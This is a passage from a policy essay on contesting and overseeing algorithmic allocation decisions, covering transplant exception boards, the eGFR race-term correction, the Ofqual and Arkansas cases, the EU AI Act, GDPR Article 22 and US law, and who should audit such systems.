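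A computer now approves requests for MELD score exceptions that meet published criteria, which UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) says exist for nine diagnoses. Doctors on the National Liver Review Board consider the rest. Between July 2022 and July 2024, they approved 84 per cent of 4,179 non-standard requests for liver cancer. This division of work seems sensible because patients with a common problem get the same answer wherever they live, and the reviewers have more time for the others. The criteria can also change. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposed a way for cancer patients treated with immunotherapy to get an exception.

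In heart allocation, by contrast, exceptions have grown to between 30 and 40 per cent of listings since a 2018 reform that was meant to reduce them, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026). A patient moves up as soon as the hospital files the request, and a regional board reviews it later. Of 11,508 patients with requests, 26.1 per cent received a transplant before the board had the form. The boards later refused 174 of those requests.

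Ahn and colleagues calculate that these recipients overtook 11,374 other candidates for 163 hearts. Each heart could have gone to only one of those candidates, so up to 163 people may have missed a heart because of a claim that a board then rejected. Reviewing requests first would be fairer to them, although a few patients might die waiting for the answer. Britain's 12-hour deadline for urgent liver appeals suggests that the wait could be short.

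### Grades and care hours

All these panels let somebody argue that a score is wrong for a particular patient. Two well-known systems outside transplantation gave people almost no way to do that.

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers sent the regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's formula did not use the predicted grades except in small classes. It used the school's past results and the pupils' earlier exams to calculate how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned the grades in rank order. If the formula allowed two A grades in chemistry, the pupil ranked third got a B, however good her work was. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had predicted.

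The pupil could not file an appeal. Her school could argue that the data were wrong or that its past results were a poor guide to that year's class, but neither she nor the school could argue that she deserved an A. Moving her up the ranking would also have moved a classmate down, as on a waiting list.

Four days after the A-level results, amid protests and threats of legal action, the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade if it was higher. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose to about 38 per cent, from about 25 per cent the year before. Ministers could end the dispute this way because there is no fixed number of A grades. They also lifted limits on university places, but medical schools could not expand immediately, and some students had to wait a year.

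In the Arkansas case, the state began using an algorithm in 2016 to set disabled people's weekly hours of home care, which nurses had previously decided. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours to 32, and that the nurse who assessed her could not explain why. One assessor had recorded that a person whose foot had been amputated had no foot problems.

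Anyone reading the amputee's form could have corrected it. But lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas discovered during their lawsuit that the software also left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy, and the cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people. To find such faults, someone had to compare the program with the rule it was supposed to follow, and a single patient's appeal was unlikely to prompt that comparison. An appeals body should therefore look for patterns among its cases and have the power to order a check of the software when several people with the same condition complain.

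### Whether a human reviewer helps

In 2022 Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller, Eduardo Velloso and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. Their reasons for calling a review fair included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of winning. The same group later found that people with a strong desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review, and that people valued talking to a reviewer partly because it let them influence the result. C is entitled to want that influence, but B, who is absent, has reason to worry about it.

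The evidence on whether human reviewers correct a model's mistakes is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff saw some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families, so they could sometimes tell that a score looked odd.

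Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different help. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to the Polish rights group Panoptykon. The software was probably not accurate enough to justify so few changes. Reviewers who do intervene can also make decisions worse. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges who were given risk scores for bail decisions overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

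In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. Few of these experiments resembled transplant allocation, but the pattern is consistent with the Allegheny case and the arithmetic of the appeals panel.

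A doctor who overrides an AI ranking of patients for a hospital bed should have to name a fact that the model lacked or handled badly. A feeling that a patient's score is too low should not be enough when someone else will lose the bed. This rule will block a few good hunches, but it will also leave a record that the hospital can use to check which overrides were right and whether some groups of patients got more of them.

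### Giving back lost waiting time

The best example of changing a rule and repairing the damage comes from American kidney transplants. For about two decades, the standard equations for estimating kidney function from creatinine raised the estimate for Black patients, by as much as 21 per cent, on the theory that they had more muscle. A patient who is not on dialysis can start building up waiting time when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 could get 21.8, and had to wait for the disease to get worse. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner if the equation left race out.

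OPTN banned the race term in July 2022. That helped new patients, but people already on the list would have kept their late starting dates. So in January 2023, OPTN gave every kidney programme a year to search its list, find the date on which each Black patient would have qualified without the race term, and apply to start their waiting time from that date.

By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's account of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. ConsultantLive reports that the study linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. A kidney specialist told ConsultantLive that patients of other races did not get fewer transplants as a result. Some of those patients must still have lost a particular kidney to someone who moved ahead. But they had been ahead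 partly because of a faulty equation, so their complaint is weaker than that of the patients whose waiting time the policy restored.

OPTN made hospitals look for the affected patients, so patients did not have to know about the equation or write a good letter. This is the policy's most important feature, and other services could copy it. However, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains that hospitals had to tell patients about the policy but did not have to tell them whether they qualified, so a patient whom the hospital had overlooked might never have known to complain. The rule requiring hospitals to tell each patient the result took effect in September 2025, according to OPTN.

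Missing records were a bigger obstacle. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, studied 274 Black patients on a large Chicago hospital's kidney transplant waiting list who might have been due credit for extra waiting time. Only 109 received it. The hospital could not find the necessary test results for 104 others, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or already had a transplant. Obayemi and colleagues suggest hiring people to help patients track down old results.

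OPTN could go further and give patients with missing records a standard credit, perhaps a year. Some of them would get time they had never lost, which would disadvantage others in the queue. But under the present rule, the people whom the equation held back bear all the harm from missing paperwork, so a modest credit seems fairer. Neither approach helps people who died before the correction or never got onto a list.

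### Minutes, days and years

When a decision must be made within minutes, as with a ventilator or a liver already on its way, a suitable appeal is a quick check for errors, as in the Pittsburgh protocol. Letting the patient's doctor check the data before the software ranks anyone is better still. Other complaints have to wait for a later review, which is too late to help those patients but may help future ones.

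When a decision takes days, there is time to argue that a case is unusual. This applies to joining a waiting list, getting extra priority on it, and most housing decisions, since a council can hold a flat empty for a week. The American liver board is the best model so far, because it has published criteria, draws reviewers from across the country, and normally decides before the patient moves up. It would be better still if patients could start a review themselves. Ahn and colleagues found that some heart centres requested exceptions for none of their patients and others for all of them, and illness alone can hardly explain that. One member of each panel could also speak for the people whom a successful appeal would push down the list, since at present nobody at the hearing has their interests as a main concern. There is little evidence on how well that would work.

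Challenges to the rule itself can take months or years, and people should be able to bring one without having been refused a liver. Patient groups and researchers are more likely than a dying patient to have the time and the data. The service should have to reply publicly by a fixed date and say what evidence would lead it to change the rule. When a British patient group objected in 2015 to the five-year cap on survival, NHSBT could have promised to reconsider the cap once longer follow-up data were available, so the group would have known when to raise the objection again.

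## Enforcement: laws, audits and responsible bodies

If NHSBT had promised in 2015 to reconsider the five-year cap and then let the date pass, the patient group could have complained, but mainly to NHSBT. Daniels and Sabin's first three conditions would give patients little protection in such a case, because a service that controls its own publications and appeals panel can leave out awkward information and decide which complaints the panel hears.

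Public pressure sometimes works without a court order. NICE and several American states rewrote their triage rules within months under legal pressure. British liver patients relied mostly on persuasion and waited years for changes that NHSBT had already agreed to. The pandemic explains some of the difference, but institutions also have more reason to respond when someone can compel them to.

### What the EU AI Act will require

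The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use in an annex. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for or receives essential public services, including health care. Another covers systems for emergency calls, ambulance dispatch and the triage of emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples including software that ranks applicants for social housing or allocates limited hours of home care. No example concerns organs, but dividing livers among eligible patients seems very similar to dividing care hours among eligible clients. A private hospital acting on its own behalf would fall outside the public services entry, but not necessarily outside the triage entry.

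A developer must design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits and override it. The hospital or agency using it must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, and must tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. Before first using the system, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. Someone who receives a seriously adverse decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

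Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff keep up to date. The right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply yet, so a patient refused today probably cannot use it.

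Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a company that sold one copy of a triage model before the duties began can keep selling the same model afterwards. This gives private hospitals a reason not to remove bias from an old model, since redesigning it may end the exemption.

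Some of the duties that matter most to patients may also not apply to triage software. If the software counts as a medical device, the European Commission would generally classify it under the rules for products, but the Act ties the impact assessment and the right to an explanation to its list of uses. It is not entirely clear how the two routes fit together, but those who use a model to choose which patients get a ventilator could have fewer duties to explain its decisions than those who use one to rank applicants for flats.

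### Formulas and human advisers

The Act covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes rules written solely by people, and guidance from 2025 also places some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition. A nurse adding up SOFA points on paper is clearly not using AI. MELD, a fixed formula, probably isn't AI either, but DynaMELD is. If an EU country used the Transplant Benefit Score, it would be arguable whether the score counted as AI. The 2026 amendments make the definition even less clear by listing expert systems, which typically apply hand-written rules, among the types of AI.

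Exempting ordinary formulas from the Act is a poor choice, because the five-year cap, the creatinine problem and the prediction that cancer prolongs life all arose in such formulas. A service could avoid the Act by using only regression. Patients might benefit if this made the score easier to check, but nobody would have to explain it to them.

The European Commission takes a much firmer position, under which a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks do not cover software that scores people, ranks them or recommends a decision. Linked AI agents count as one system, so the Toronto group could not avoid the rules in Europe by treating each member of its AI committee separately.

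Software that summarises medical reports for an official can qualify for an exception if the official also reviews the relevant information. That seems too generous when time is short, because a summary that omits the fact that a patient has never been able to speak could decide the case as surely as a score would. The developer judges whether its own product qualifies, but it must document its reasoning, which regulators can ask to see.

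### The right to contest an automated decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including by a formula, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law all require safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

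The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a potential loophole. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after a German credit agency supplied a poor score. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Had the court accepted the agency's argument, neither company would have owed the applicant protection under Article 22.

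The same reasoning could apply to more patients on a waiting list than a transplant service might expect. When a computer offers a liver to J, a surgeon decides whether to accept it. Nobody separately decides to refuse H, who is further down the list, so for H the ranking is effectively the whole decision. The claim that "a surgeon always has the final say" is therefore true only for J. A court might still treat livers differently from loans, for instance by holding that missing one offer is not significant enough when another may come next week.

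In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed that the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

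Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in 2025. The new version allows most solely automated decisions with safeguards and keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality, which the Court of Appeal applied to police facial recognition in the Bridges case (2020). The court found that the police had breached the duty because they had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy as an excuse. This is close to the duty to measure that Heinrichs wanted to add to the relevance condition. In the EU, organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data to check for bias, under strict conditions, but this permission does not oblige them to check.

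### Hearings and discrimination in the United States

The American Constitution does not mention algorithms, but it forbids the government to take away someone's property without due process. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the written procedure and a later hearing were enough. To decide how much process a person is due, courts weigh:

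- the interest at stake for the person;
- the risk of a mistake under the present procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

When a review delays the allocation of a hospital bed, much of the harm falls on other patients. Suppose reviews corrected one refusal in 50, and each correction raised survival by 10 percentage points. The average gain would be 0.2 percentage points per case. If the delay lowered survival by more than 0.2 points per case, the hospital should not hold the review before the decision. Courts do not apply the test through arithmetic like this, but it explains why they might require a full hearing before a benefit cut and only a quick data check before a triage decision.

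D would have trouble reaching the balancing test. People already receiving a benefit usually have a property interest in it, but someone hoping for a scarce one often does not. The Constitution also does not generally bind private hospitals. Due process therefore helps people like the Arkansas home-care clients more than it helps patients on a waiting list. In 2016, for example, a federal judge in Idaho found that the state's formula for setting disabled people's care budgets violated due process because its results were arbitrary.

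Discrimination law covers more hospitals. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The definition includes tools that are not automated, such as a paper triage score. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

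That duty would have applied to the race term in the kidney equation, but it is unclear whether it would have required anyone to examine SOFA, which does not use race as an input. The rule's future is also uncertain. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the section on decision tools in place. An executive order earlier that year had directed agencies to give low priority to cases about neutrally worded rules that have unequal effects. The responsible agency could therefore give a patient's complaint low priority even when the rule supports it.

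### Which conditions the law serves

France has dealt most directly with publicity. Its universities used local algorithms to help sort applications made through a national website, and a student union wanted to see them. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld a law that limited access to the algorithms, partly to protect the secrecy of academic deliberations. But the Council required each university to publish its criteria afterwards and state how far it had relied on an algorithm. In 2018 the Council had ruled that a public authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.

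| Legal duty | Condition it serves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| France: publish the criteria and the algorithm's role | Publicity | Concerns university admissions |
| GDPR: explain how the result came about | Publicity, appeals | A human who really weighs the case takes it outside Article 22 |
| AI Act: explain a decision on request | Publicity | May not cover triage software that is a medical device |
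| AI Act: assess the impact on rights | Relevance | The body that wants to use the system writes the assessment |
| US rule on decision tools | Relevance | The duty to search covers direct inputs, not proxies |
| AI Act: human oversight | Appeals | The overseer may simply agree with the system |
| GDPR and Mathews: a chance to contest the decision | Appeals | Someone waiting for a scarce good may have no entitlement to it |
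| US transplant regulations: public comment and periodic review | Publicity, revision | Organs only |
| AI Act: fines and regulators' access to documents | Enforcement | Each country decides how far to fine its public bodies |

These laws do the least to enforce the relevance condition. They rule out some bad reasons, but none requires a service to show that fair-minded people could accept its weights. That may be for the best, because a judge who had to approve the weights would soon be choosing between urgency and benefit. The law can more sensibly require a service to state its reasons, measure the effects and answer objections.

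### Records that someone can review

These duties can achieve little without records of what happened. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, borrow an idea from English administrative law, in which judges review the whole process behind an official's decision. They want organisations to record how a system is commissioned, designed and tested, as well as its individual decisions and their consequences. An explanation of the model covers only a small part of this process, and it leaves the person who lost out to understand the model and find the fault.

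They also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when people do not think to record something that later matters. This may have happened with the Transplant Benefit Score, since Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why NHSBT had kept the five-year cap. A short note explaining the decision might have been more useful than the code. Other records should show which version of the formula ranked each patient, what data it used, who declined an offer, and why anyone departed from the list.

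Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters, so a service should decide in advance who will need each record. It must also keep each record for as long as it will be needed. The AI Act will require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be enough for a complaint about one decision but is far too short for checking a forecast of five-year survival.

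### Keeping some cases for people

Even good records of a system's decisions don't show what would have happened without it. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that agencies have people decide a random sample of cases by hand. The agency, the courts and the public could then compare the machine's decisions with the human ones. Random selection prevents the agency from choosing cases that make its software look good.

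They call this "prospective benchmarking", and it suits the large benefits agencies they studied better than it suits a hospital. A hospital that makes 1,000 bed decisions a year might reserve 50 for doctors. If 68 per cent of patients survived under the model and 64 per cent under the doctors, the hospital would need about 1,160 reserved cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them would take 23 years, and patients in the reserved cases would get the worse procedure during that time.

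A transplant service could use a safer version, in which doctors rank a random sample of past lists without seeing the computer's order, so nobody's treatment depends on the result. If the doctors put a patient under 40 first on 15 of 50 lists, and the computer did so on only three, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Fifty lists might therefore have been enough to expose how the liver score ranked young patients, although they could not have shown whose ranking saved more lives.

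A large disagreement between the score and the doctors' rankings should be investigated by someone other than the people who built the score. The disagreement alone doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the doctors' rankings can also be wrong. The Seattle committee, for example, would have wrongly disagreed with a fair algorithm.

### Who should check the service

NHSBT's committees wrote the liver rule, its computers run it, and its monitoring committee watches the results. The people involved know the subject better than almost anyone else and have no obvious wish to harm young patients, but they chose the measures of success as well as the formula. Engstrom and Ho describe Sunnyvale, a Californian city that the Clinton administration praised in 1993 for measuring its own performance. When its overall index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it abandoned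 the index.

Courts are independent, but they usually act only when someone sues, and they are better at striking down a rule than at writing one, as the German triage rulings showed. An AI regulator can demand documents but may know little about liver transplants. A commercial auditor may know more, but the service it audits pays its fee. A parliamentary committee has the public authority that Lazar looks for, but few of its members could test a survival model.

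These jobs would be better split among three bodies. A body that includes patients and members of the public should choose the aims and weights, and the transplant service should run the system. A small independent reviewer, paid from public funds and answerable to parliament, should check the results. The reviewer would need the right to see individual records in confidence, run the software on test cases, publish its findings and get a reply by a fixed date. There is little direct evidence that this arrangement works better than others, but it would stop the service from being the only judge of its own rule.

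A contract can prevent even a well-designed review body from examining an AI system. Hickok (2022), in *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems*, warns that public bodies may not understand the systems they buy, and notes that US federal purchasing rules exclude source code and algorithms from one category of data that suppliers provide. A hospital should secure the review body's access before it signs, because the supplier has little reason to agree afterwards.

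The power to stop a system is the hardest to design. If a regulator orders a bank to switch off a credit score, applicants will wait a few weeks for their loans. A donated liver can't be kept that long, so the transplant service must use another rule that night, which may be worse. Each new score should have a fallback that the service has already tested and published, usually the previous rule with its known faults corrected. The reviewer could then suspend a score when the evidence showed that the fallback would do less harm, and would have to publish that comparison.
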